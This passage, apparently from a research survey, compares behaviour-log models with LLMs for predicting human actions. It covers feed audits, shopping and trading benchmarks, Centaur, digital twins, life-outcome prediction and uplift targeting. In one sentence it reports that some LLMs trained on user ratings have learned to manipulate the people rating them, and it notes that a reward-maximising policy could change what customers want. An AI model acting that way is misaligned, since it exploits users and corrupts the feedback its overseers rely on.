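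The best real evidence in Kleinberg et al. comes from an audit of Facebook's Feed algorithm, which ranks posts by people's existing friends. For white users in the United States, the algorithm ranked Black friends' posts lower than white friends' posts, and the reverse was true for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The gap remained after the auditors accounted for how interested users were in the posts. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally.

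Kleinberg et al. argue that Feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks, in which people tend to favour their own group. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends learns from more deliberate choices, and the auditors didn't find the same pattern there. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tools differ in other ways, but in a laboratory experiment, bias also seemed to increase when people had to choose quickly. The survey answers are weaker evidence, because people may not admit to a researcher that they prefer posts from their own group.

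One partial solution is to give more weight to slower behaviour, such as finishing an article or commenting on it, although slower behaviour is biased too. Another is to survey a small number of people and apply the results to others like them. If 50-year-olds regret eating a lot of Doritos and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, a pantry could apply that pattern to owners who weren't surveyed. Kleinberg et al. think a full solution would need mathematical models of psychology that mostly don't exist yet.

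Models that learn from people's written judgements have the same problem. A model trained on radiologists' reports learns what radiologists write, including the mistakes they make when tired. Text has an advantage over records of actions only when writers explain what they want after thinking about it, which they do more often in a letter of complaint than in a quick reply.

### What an outsider can inspect

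Suppose an LLM writes to Dana, "Only two pairs left in your size." Anyone who gets a copy of the message can recognise the pressure and check whether the claim is true. A ranking can influence people even when nothing on the screen is objectionable. Every post in the Facebook audit was a genuine post by a friend, but the order of the posts influenced users, many of whom read only the first few.

To detect bias in a ranking, an auditor needs to know which posts the system could have shown and where it placed each one. The auditor also needs a baseline to compare the ranking with, such as newest first or what users would choose on reflection. Whether the ranking counts as biased can depend on which baseline the auditor uses. Even ten posts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, and none is obviously neutral.

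According to Morewedge and colleagues, outsiders can run some audits with volunteers' accounts, automated accounts or data a company makes public. A/B tests give cleaner evidence but require the company's cooperation.

Text is easier to inspect because people can read it, but inspection still isn't easy. Each of a chatbot's messages may reach only one person, so outsiders need to collect them first. They also can't tell from a single message why a customer received it, or whether another customer got a gentler version.

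### How far text alone gets a model

Because people write so much about their lives, an LLM might predict behaviour well without being trained on logs of it. Lu and colleagues tested this with 230,965 actions from 31,865 Amazon sessions by 3,526 people who had agreed to share their data. Given the current page and the shopper's earlier actions in the session, a model had to predict the next action: a click, a search or closing the window. It scored a point only for an exact match, including the search terms or the product clicked.

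The researchers also had the models predict whether each session would end in a purchase. They scored these predictions using F1, which is high only if a model identifies most of the real purchases and rarely predicts one that doesn't happen.

| Model | Next action correct | Purchase prediction (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.86% | 20.01% |
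| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and invented reasons | 17.26% | 33.86% |

After training on shoppers' actions, a much smaller model beat DeepSeek-R1, the best of the prompted LLMs. The invented reasons only slightly improved Qwen's accuracy in predicting the next action but helped it more in predicting purchases.

Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, often to correct or refine a search, and rarely used filters. The prompted models tended to stick with the first search, apply filters and buy something. In one session, a shopper searched for "disney gift" and then "disney gift card". The fine-tuned model predicted the second search, while Claude clicked on a product. The prompted models also often carried on when the person had given up and closed the window. Lu and colleagues suspect that training LLMs to complete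 tasks makes them poor at imitating people who give up.

Only 14% of the sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same share, always predicting a purchase would give an F1 score of about 24% for predicting purchases, which is higher than DeepSeek-R1's. The version of Qwen trained with reasons was the only model comfortably above that.

But next-action accuracy may make the models look worse than they are. Exact matching gives no credit for a search that means the same thing in different words. The models also read simplified page code, without the pictures or layout that shoppers saw. On a second dataset, from 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 matched 21.28% of actions and the fine-tuned Qwen matched 35.14%. These LLMs all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The winning model was also an LLM, so the test measures how much training on logs improves an LLM and doesn't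 compare LLMs with models trained only on behaviour.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't reveal how much an LLM's general knowledge is worth. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose measuring it in people. They train an ordinary statistical model on data from more and more people until it predicts as well as the LLM, and call the number it needs the LLM's equivalent sample size. If e_N is the average error of the statistical model after training on N people, and e_LLM is the LLM's error, the equivalent sample size is

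N* = min { N : e_N ≤ e_LLM }.

Suppose an LLM makes wrong predictions about 30% of Dana's fellow customers. If a simple model is wrong 36% of the time after training on 100 customers, 31% after 400 and 30% after 500, the LLM's knowledge is as useful for prediction as data on 500 customers. A shop with records of 50 customers should use the LLM, and a shop with 50,000 should train its own model.

Gao and colleagues applied this to the 2021 wave of a long-running survey of American households. They described each respondent to ChatGPT-4 as a persona, with details such as age, job, education and state, and asked for one missing fact. They compared it with two statistical methods, a linear one and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The figures are lower limits, set so that the true value should be at least as high with 95% confidence:

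| Missing fact | ChatGPT-4's error | Worth at least, against the linear method | Worth at least, against the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns or rents a home | 24% wrong | 676 people | 590 people |
| Drinks | 40% wrong | 59 people | 41 people |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | 20 people | 17 people |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 person | 1 person |

ChatGPT-4 was wrong about equally often on smoking and home ownership, but the error rate alone doesn't show how much its knowledge helped. On home ownership, its knowledge was as useful as data from hundreds of people. On smoking, it may have added nothing, because most Americans don't smoke and a method with very little data can already do well.

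These values depend on the LLM, the prompt and the statistical method, and they come from survey questions, which are easier to describe in words than a stream of clicks. But even the highest of the lower limits is only a few hundred people, and companies train on millions. That fits the results for PLUM and BehaveGPT, where starting from an LLM brought little or no benefit once there were plenty of logs. Text is most useful when a company has few records, as with a new product or market.

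### Models that learn from both

Several teams have tried to get the benefits of both kinds of data by giving an LLM data about behaviour. Khandelwal and colleagues, mostly from Adobe, wrote the behaviour out as text. Their Large Content and Behavior Model starts from an LLM with 13 billion parameters and learns from descriptions of YouTube videos. The description of each scene might contain the speech, a caption of the picture and a "replay" score from 0 to 100 for how often viewers rewatched it. The model is trained to predict the behaviour from the content and the content from the behaviour. The data also include 168 million Twitter posts by companies, with their likes.

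In one test, the model predicted the replay scores for the end of a video, and a prediction counted as right if it was within 5 points. The model was right 53% of the time, against 39% for the best GPT-4 result. But it was given the scores for the rest of the video, and neighbouring scenes often have similar scores. With every score hidden, the model was right 17% of the time, GPT-4 14% and random guessing 10%. So most of the model's success came from extending the scores it was given, and only a little from recognising which scenes people like. The scores also describe whole audiences, so the model learns nothing about individual viewers.

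The retail Large Behavior Model from the company Amity, published in July 2026, does predict what individuals do. Modecrua and colleagues trained it on about 160,000 purchase records from 1,500 customers of a real retailer with 38,516 products. The system turns each customer's history into a written profile of habits such as price sensitivity and favourite categories. It adds details of three similar products to the prompt and asks the LLM for a decision. Training has three stages: learning from purchases written out as text, learning to answer in a set format, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct decisions.

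On four tasks, such as predicting whether a customer bought an item or what else went into the basket, the best version averaged 88.7%, against 80.1% for GPT-5.5. The gains depended heavily on the prompt. On a harder test, accuracy was near chance without evidence about the customer's past purchases and about 60% with the names of similar items. It rose to 95.9% when the prompt stated the similarity plainly, against 73.4% for GPT-5.5 with the same information, but that statement may have left the model little to work out.

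Elsewhere the results were mixed. GPT-5.5 was better than the model at telling a customer's real shopping trip from a decoy, by 81.2% to 68.9%. The researchers also tested the model on other companies' data, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The model scored 0.772 at predicting who would use vouchers on the shopping site Lazada without training on Lazada's data, which was higher than GPT-5.5's score. With that training, it scored 0.827. On data from Shopee, another shopping site, it scored only 0.65, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.825. Modecrua and colleagues suggest that Shopee's useful signals were hidden in codes and engineered numbers that are hard to express in a prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 is also an LLM and scored well.

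These are a company's results for its own system. The test used new baskets from the same 1,500 customers, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict the retailer's other customers.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) built Be.FM by fine-tuning versions of Llama 3.1 on economic games played by 68,779 people, personality tests from 17,667 people and summaries of 2,703 economics articles. Like Centaur, it learned mainly from people who knew they were taking part in a study or a test. The first version used no activity logs, though the researchers plan to add them.

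Be.FM is good at predicting how a population will behave, but much weaker at predicting individuals. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. The distance between the larger Be.FM model's distribution of decisions and the human distribution was about a quarter of the distance for GPT-4o. When Be.FM predicted individuals' personality scores from age, race and gender, the correlation with their real scores was only 0.10 to 0.13, and its average error was slightly larger than GPT-4o's. Demographics contain little information about personality, so no model could have done very well.

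Other hybrids are designed to recommend real items and talk about them. *Catalog-Native LLM* (2025) adds a token for every item to an LLM's vocabulary, then sends words and items through partly separate routes in the network so that they interfere less with each other. NEO, the model in *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning*, can mix text and catalogue items in one answer and adjust its recommendations in response to written instructions.

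### Is the distinction disappearing?

One objection to this comparison is that the two kinds of model may soon be the same thing. Developers now train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and advertisers use LLMs to write adverts. YouTube's PLUM is a strong example of such a hybrid because it could still write ordinary text after its training on watch histories (He et al.).

A model doesn't have to be one kind or the other, as the objection says, but the differences described above come mostly from the data, so they affect any model that learns from it. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer is an event in a behaviour log. Users can rate only the answers the chatbot gave them, which creates exposure bias. They may click because the answer was useful or because it flattered them, which creates an inversion problem. An LLM trained on such ratings takes on both problems, and some LLMs have learned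 from user feedback to manipulate the people who give it.

The merger doesn't make private logs less important either. He and colleagues note that LLMs without special training have persistently done worse than dedicated recommenders, even on small public datasets. An LLM can learn to predict Dana's next purchase only if someone gives it records like Dana's, and few organisations have them.

In advertising, a company could use a behaviour model to decide which customer to email and when, such as Dana at Wednesday lunchtime, and an LLM to write the email. An auditor could check the wording from a copy of the email, but would need the company's records to find out why it went to Dana and who got a different offer.

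## How far human behaviour can be predicted

How predictable people are depends on what someone wants to predict. The target may be one person's next action (whether a shopper buys a pair of boots), the course of a life over years (whether someone will have a job at 50), or a population's average response (the share of customers who will still buy after a price rise).

A model that predicts individuals poorly can still predict a total very well. Suppose 10,000 customers reach Dana's position, with boots in the basket and the delivery charges on the screen, and each buys with probability 0.34. Buying is the most likely action, so a model that must predict one action per customer will always predict buying, and will be wrong about 66% of them. The same model will forecast 3,400 sales. If the customers decide independently, the actual number will be within 93 of that forecast 95% of the time,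 an error of less than 3%. The individual errors cancel out unless something affects everyone at once, such as a rival shop's sale.

A prediction may go wrong because of the data, the model or the behaviour. The log may lack something important, such as the arrival of Dana's train, in which case more data would help. The model may make poor use of what the log contains, in which case a better model would help. Or Dana may be inconsistent, and act differently on two occasions that look the same in every respect anyone could record. Neither more data nor a better model would help with that.

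### What a viewer will watch next

In *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, published in May 2026, Netflix's researchers looked for the point at which larger models stop helping. They compared models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting those that represent titles, on the same data and test. Netflix trains on 2 trillion behaviour tokens per cycle, one for each event in a viewer's history, and retrains as tastes and the catalogue change.

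The researchers measured success by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each viewer, the model ranks the titles and scores 1 if the title the viewer chose is first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth. MRR is the average of these scores. If three viewers' choices are ranked first, fourth and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.45. An MRR of about 0.31 could mean that the chosen title came first 31% of the time and far down the list otherwise, or that it came about third every time.

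MRR rose with size along a power law with a ceiling:

P(N) = P₀ − (N / N₀)^(−a)

Here N is the number of parameters, P₀ is the ceiling, and N₀ and a determine how quickly the model approaches it. The subtracted term is the gap below the ceiling, and every tenfold increase in N shrinks it by the same factor. For example, if the gap is 0.08 and a tenfold increase halves it, two such increases reduce it to 0.04 and then 0.02, so each increase gains half as much as the one before.

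The researchers fitted the curve separately to three broad kinds of task. They don't reveal which parts of the app each one covers.

| What the task depends on | Fitted ceiling (MRR) | Loss when predictions are two days old | Gain of the new 1-billion model in a live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 0.311 | 4% at most | 22.5% |
| What the viewer has been doing recently | 0.604 | 41% | 11.3% |
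| Timing, availability and general demand | 1.075 | 18% | 7.4% |

MRR can't exceed 1, and the researchers attribute the excess in the last row to estimation error. All the ceilings are extrapolations. The curve with a ceiling fitted the results better than a straight line against the logarithm of size, with typical errors 15% to 62% smaller. However, the curve has an extra adjustable number, which makes a close fit easier.

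The order of the ceilings on predictability is more believable than their exact values. The most predictable task depends least on who the viewer is. When a hit series releases an episode, a model needs little information about a person to predict what they will watch.

The researchers treat the ceiling for long-term taste as a limit of their current data and training method rather than of human behaviour. Another of their experiments supports this. Ordinary training rewards the model only for predicting the next title. If someone is going to watch two films this week, the order may be arbitrary, but the model is still penalised for predicting the right film on the wrong night. When the researchers trained the model to predict the next five valuable titles instead, giving more weight to the soonest, MRR for long-term taste rose by 19.6%. At least part of the earlier shortfall therefore came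 from the training target.

Services often store predictions and reuse them to save computing power, but the predictions become less accurate as they age. For the tasks that depend on recent activity, MRR fell by 31% after one day and 41% after two. By then, some viewers have already watched the title the model predicted. Training on several future titles raised MRR for two-day-old predictions by 22–28% on all three kinds of task, but it made fresh predictions worse on the two more time-sensitive kinds.

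The live trial ran for a week on a million users' requests, without changing what they saw. The larger model also had a new training target and a new way of handling unfamiliar titles, so its gains can't be credited to size alone.

### What a trader will do next

A simpler choice makes it easier to see how much a person's history adds to a prediction. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce, used public records from Polymarket, where people bet on events by buying and selling shares in each outcome. It tested LLMs on predicting the trades of 2,000 accounts and which outcome each account would end up backing in each market.

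Without an account's history, the LLM was right 53% of the time both about whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale and about the final position. With history, the best model, GPT-5.4, was right 75% of the time about the next trade and 73% of the time about the final position. Raw recent trades worked best for predicting the next trade, while a written summary of the account's habits worked best for the final position. Predictions of trades kept improving with more history, so the amount of data was one limit on accuracy.

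The LLMs' lack of training on the trading logs probably also limited their accuracy. In the Amazon shopping test, training on logs roughly quadrupled a small LLM's accuracy. The trading records also leave out things that matter, such as how much money a trader has left. An account isn't always run by a person, either. Yang and colleagues used data only up to the end of 2025 because trading jumped in January 2026, plausibly through automation, and some earlier accounts may have been automated too. Part of the 75% may therefore reflect how predictable software is.

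### Centaur and its critics

Laboratory experiments remove many of these complications because researchers know exactly what each participant saw. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an LLM that the researchers fine-tuned on choices from 160 psychology experiments. They used data from 90% of the participants for training and tested the model on the rest, then on experiments that differed from its training data.

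The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person made, calculated as a geometric mean from the published losses. The specialised models are psychologists' existing models of particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| New story: magic carpets replace spaceships | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
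| New structure: three slot machines instead of two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| New subject: logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | None |

Centaur did better in every row, though the specialised model for the task with three slot machines had to use settings fitted to a task with two machines. Outside experts told heise online that the method was sound but that laboratory results don't yet carry over to complex everyday situations. One of them, Markus Langer, questioned whether 64% accuracy is good. That figure comes from a single game in which Centaur, like the human participants, had to guess other people's moves, so it isn't an overall success rate.

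A more serious criticism concerns how Centaur behaves when it generates a series of choices on its own. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a realistic series of choices. Suppose a player picks the left slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it generated the choices itself, starting with the left machine, it would never switch.

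When Centaur played a game like this using its own previous choices, it adapted only weakly to the change. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama without the fine-tuning predicted individual choices less well but switched more convincingly. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people did. A small specialised model beat it at both prediction and simulation on that test, so the limit there lies in Centaur.

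Binz and colleagues had already run Centaur on its own choices in three experiments. In one, which tests how people balance trying new options against using known ones, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same experiment and found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't explore more when it had more turns left. Both results can be true, because different patterns of choices can earn similar totals. Namazova and colleagues' slot-machine result is weaker evidence because it compared Centaur with a simulated learner, not people.

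Other critics object that good predictions wouldn't make Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on answers can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that reaches the same answers another way.

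Binz and colleagues point out that Centaur's internal activity predicts people's brain scans better than Llama's does, but this correlation doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Their better reply is a case study in which people used four experts' ratings to choose between two products. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler theory didn't. From these they developed a short formula, a weighted mix of two known rules of thumb, that predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did. A model can evidently help researchers find an explanation even if it doesn't provide one. For anyone who wants only forecasts, the missing mechanism matters mainly when conditions change, because past accuracy is then a weaker guide to future accuracy.

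### Digital twins of particular people

Centaur's training data include almost nothing about who the participants were. A digital twin, by contrast, is an LLM that receives a large amount of information about one person and answers questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins with 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article, and their twins answered the same questions. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) reports that the study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 and that the twins ran on GPT-4.1.

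| What the LLM knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No LLM, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Even random answers score fairly high on this measure. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. The personal details raised the correlation only slightly.

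The twins weren't good at predicting averages either. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't fix this, because their answers tend to be wrong in the same direction, such as being too rational or too favourable towards technology.

The kind of data may be part of the problem. A later version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) applies Peng and colleagues' benchmarks to simulations based on people's richer accounts of themselves. These simulations agreed more with the participants than with the underlying LLM, whereas Peng's twins did not. Simulations based on short persona descriptions stereotyped people about as strongly as Peng's twins did.

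More of the same data doesn't always help, though. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test from MIT and other institutions in which LLMs read interviews with 54 people, then predicted their answers about new situations in areas such as healthcare and housing. An interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 40% to 63%, but Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 62% to 59% as it received more rounds of interviews. GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether someone's view on healthcare would change, although when it correctly expected a change, it usually got the direction right.

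This test also gives a rough idea of how much of the error comes from people's own inconsistency. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 86% of the time. The best model matched them 69% of the time. Inconsistency might explain 14 of its 31 percentage points of error, and the other 17 would come from the data and the model. However, people's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. In two experiments, Centaur predicted choices better than such an estimate should have allowed, which can happen when a model uses context that the estimate ignores.

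### How a life will turn out

Predicting a life is harder because so much can happen between the prediction and the outcome. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a study of 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers gave 160 teams these data, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and asked them to predict the same outcomes for other families. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

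The organisers scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation between families that a model accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple model using four variables chosen by a social scientist did almost as well.

The teams used very different methods but tended to fail on the same families, so the choice of model is an unlikely explanation. Limits in the data are a better one, since the teams had only a few thousand families to learn from and no records from the six years before the outcomes. Some outcomes are probably also inherently hard to predict. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that many such outcomes should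 remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. For example, a death in the family when a child is 12 can change the child's grades at 15, and no survey at nine could record it.

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes life2vec, a transformer trained on data from Danish national registers, which cover about six million people. The team represented each life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change in income, and trained the model on these sequences. Life2vec then predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It was right about 78% of the time and beat the other methods the team tried.

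That accuracy comes from a test group in which half the people had died. In the general population, very few people of this age die within four years. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 will die, and that the model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who live. It will correctly flag 156 people and wrongly flag 2,156, so only about 7% of the people it flags will die. An insurer could still use such a model to set prices for large groups, but it would be poor at predicting whether a particular person will die.

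Life2vec may have succeeded partly because death is easier to predict from records than outcomes such as eviction, and not only because it had more data than the Fragile Families teams. Death at these ages often follows an illness that is already in the registers, while an eviction may result from a landlord's decision that isn't in any record of the family.

### What a population will do

Predicting averages avoids much of this trouble, but a model can get the average right and still misrepresent the population. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question. A model that always answers yes predicts 60% of individuals correctly but misses all the disagreement among them. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the split in the population, but matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals.

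*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which has the same name as the Polymarket benchmark, shows this trade-off. It tested 20 models on economic games and personality questionnaires, and scored their predictions both person by person and across the whole population. Centaur came 18th on individuals and second on populations. Its answers varied 93% as much as people's did, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose LLMs.

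No model predicted individuals well. Given a person's demographics, the best model got 32% of their questionnaire answers right. Given all their other answers as well, the best got 49%. Fine-tuning two LLMs on 650,000 records of behaviour improved their predictions of populations by 46% to 63%, but of individuals by only 4% to 12%.

Better models should be able to predict populations much more accurately than today's do. Huang and colleagues used the slight differences between random samples of real people to estimate the smallest error a perfect model could have. The best model's error was on average 4.6 times that minimum, so people's inconsistency can't explain most of it.

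One candidate for predicting human behaviour is the decision model, a recent kind of AI that takes a description of a situation and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight LLMs as stand-ins for people. In a survey on how households would respond to a change in income, six of the LLMs predicted the spread of answers less accurately than assigning equal probability to all seven options. The four leading decision models did better than every LLM. In economic games, they also came closer to the spread of people's choices, but the LLMs were better at identifying the most common choice.

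The most realistic test used a 2017 experiment in which applicants for call-centre work chose between two versions of the job, such as an office job and a lower-paid one with the option to work from home. As the pay gap widened, the share of applicants choosing each job changed gradually. The decision models reproduced this pattern, while the LLMs tended to switch abruptly at a particular wage. About a quarter of the real applicants hadn't paid attention and chose at random, which Saxena and colleagues corrected for before comparing their choices with the models'. The models almost never chose at random, so a simulated workforce would still be more careful than a real one.

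The team also estimates that simulating 10,000 people over 50 rounds of decisions would cost $3 to $9 with the cheapest leading decision model, compared with $400 to $600 with the larger LLMs.

Polling is a harder test for LLMs because they have to reproduce the differences between groups as well as the overall average. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. *SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets from around the world, found that the best LLMs had "meaningful but modest" success at simulating people.

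A model may predict the results of old experiments well partly because it read the findings during training. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own tests, but cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which found that LLMs could also predict treatment effects in experiments published after the models' training ended.

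## From predicting an action to causing it

In a hypothetical example, a shop can give one discount code to either of two customers. Asha will buy with probability 0.90 without the code and 0.91 with it. For Ben, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.25. A model that ranks customers by how likely they are to buy will pick Asha. The shop will then gain 0.01 sales on average, and will usually give a discount to someone who would have paid full price. Sending the code to Ben would gain 0.15 sales on average, fifteen times as many.

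What matters here is uplift, the change in the probability of an action that an intervention causes. If x is everything the shop knows about a customer,

uplift(x) = P(buy | x, do(send)) − P(buy | x, do(not send)).

The "do" means that the shop sends the code regardless of what it would normally have done for such a customer. A behaviour model trained on ordinary logs estimates P(buy | x, sent), which is how often similar customers bought when the log shows that they were sent a code. The two probabilities can differ greatly because shops choose whom to contact.

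Suppose a shop sends most of its reminder emails to keen customers:

| | Emailed | Of these, bought | Not emailed | Of these, bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen customers | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |
| Casual customers | 100 | 6 (6%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| All customers | 1,000 | 276 (27.6%) | 1,000 | 64 (6.4%) |

If the log doesn't record who is keen, a model will predict a 27.6% chance of a purchase after an email and a 6.4% chance without one. But the email itself adds only 2 percentage points in each group. If the shop emailed the 1,000 customers it used to skip, it would gain about 20 sales, not the 212 that the forecasts suggest.

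A longer history helps, because what people search for and view partly shows how keen they are. The shop still can't tell from the log whether something important is missing. It also can't check the uplift for one person, since Ben either gets the code or doesn't. A randomised experiment avoids both problems.

### Three ways to choose what to show

The simplest policy shows each person whatever the model predicts they are most likely to respond to. It needs only the logs a firm already has, and it is nearly right for some goals. Nobody can click on an advert that isn't on the screen, so the predicted click rate is the uplift in clicks, provided the firm has dealt with exposure bias. The policy goes wrong with things people also do unprompted, such as buying boots, renewing a subscription or opening an app.

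A firm that wants more people to take an action can estimate each person's uplift, which is how much an offer raises their chance of taking it, and give the offer to the people with the highest uplift. To estimate uplift, the firm needs a randomised experiment with that offer or a very similar offer. One method is to train one model on the people who got the offer and another on those who didn't, then subtract the second model's prediction for each person from the first's.

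This takes a lot of data because most effects are small. A shop can measure a purchase rate of 10% to within one percentage point with about 3,500 customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a code raises the rate from 10% to 11%, it needs about 15,000 customers with the code and another 15,000 without. Finding out which kinds of customer respond takes many more customers.

Reinforcement learning considers more than the next action. It looks for the policy π that makes the following total as large as possible:

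J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, such as one point per sale, and E is the average over customers when π chooses what they see. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose sending a code brings 1 sale per customer today but only 0.2 on each of the next two visits, because people have stocked up. Without the code, each visit brings 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 1 + 0.18 + 0.162 = 1.342 with the code and 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.626 without it. A policy that maximises J therefore doesn't send the code, even though sending it would increase today's sales. A policy could also increase J by changing what customers want, if that raised later sales.

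The training data must record, in sequence, what information the service had, what it showed and what happened next. What it showed must vary enough to allow a comparison of the alternatives. A firm can experiment on live users, reuse old logs in which similar people saw different things, or train the policy using a behaviour model to simulate users. Simulation is the cheapest option, but the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

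*Contrastive State Augmentations for Reinforcement Learning-Based Recommender Systems* (2023) used a simulation of the Chinese video app Kuaishou to test the benefit of looking ahead. The reward was the proportion of each video that a user watched. Over ten rounds of recommendations, the policies trained by reinforcement learning had a growing lead over models with ordinary training.

### Who responds to a nudge

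Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, compared prediction with uplift in a real campaign. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural-design organisation ideas42 sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share of students who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

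Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should have reminded in 2017 if it could have contacted only half of them. They could test any rule for choosing students without a new experiment, because the reminders had gone to students at random. About half of the students a rule would pick had received a reminder, and about half of those it would skip had not. The outcomes of these students show what the rule would have achieved.

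| Who gets a reminder | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without one | Under a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half with the highest uplift, according to a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the highest uplift, according to a simpler formula | About 75% |
| Everyone | 100% |

A causal forest repeatedly splits people by characteristics such as age and grades, looking for groups in which the intervention's effect differs most.

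Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message is a weak prompt that works best on people who are already close to applying. For example, students who had dropped out during the year responded less than those still enrolled.

The formula in the fourth row combines prediction with the experiment. It starts from each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder, and is based on the assumption that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A reminder that raises a 50% chance to 57% would then raise 10% to 12.8% and 90% to 92.3%, so students whose chance starts near 50% gain the most.

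This is a mixed result for uplift models. Reminding the students most likely to apply also worked well, and it beat the causal forest when the university could remind a large share of students. The forest's estimates were noisy, even with over 25,000 students in the study. Unlike the invented Ben, who responds far more than Asha, the real students with a low chance of applying responded least. The university could have guessed that it should remind the likely applicants, but it would have needed an experiment to confirm this.

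Companies face the same choice when they try to stop customers from leaving. Many predict who is about to leave and send those people an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used field data, including a wireless company's, to argue that companies should instead target the customers whom an offer is most likely to keep. The American Marketing Association (2019) calls this targeting by "lift" rather than "risk". According to Athey and colleagues, Ascarza found that targeting by risk did considerably worse.

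Offers meant to keep customers can even drive them away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) analysed a field experiment in which a company tried to keep customers by recommending different price plans. Such campaigns often have the opposite of the intended effect, according to an interview with Iyengar in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. One plausible reason is that the message prompts people to think about their bill. A model that predicts only who will leave can't identify the customers who react this way, but an uplift model can give them a negative score.

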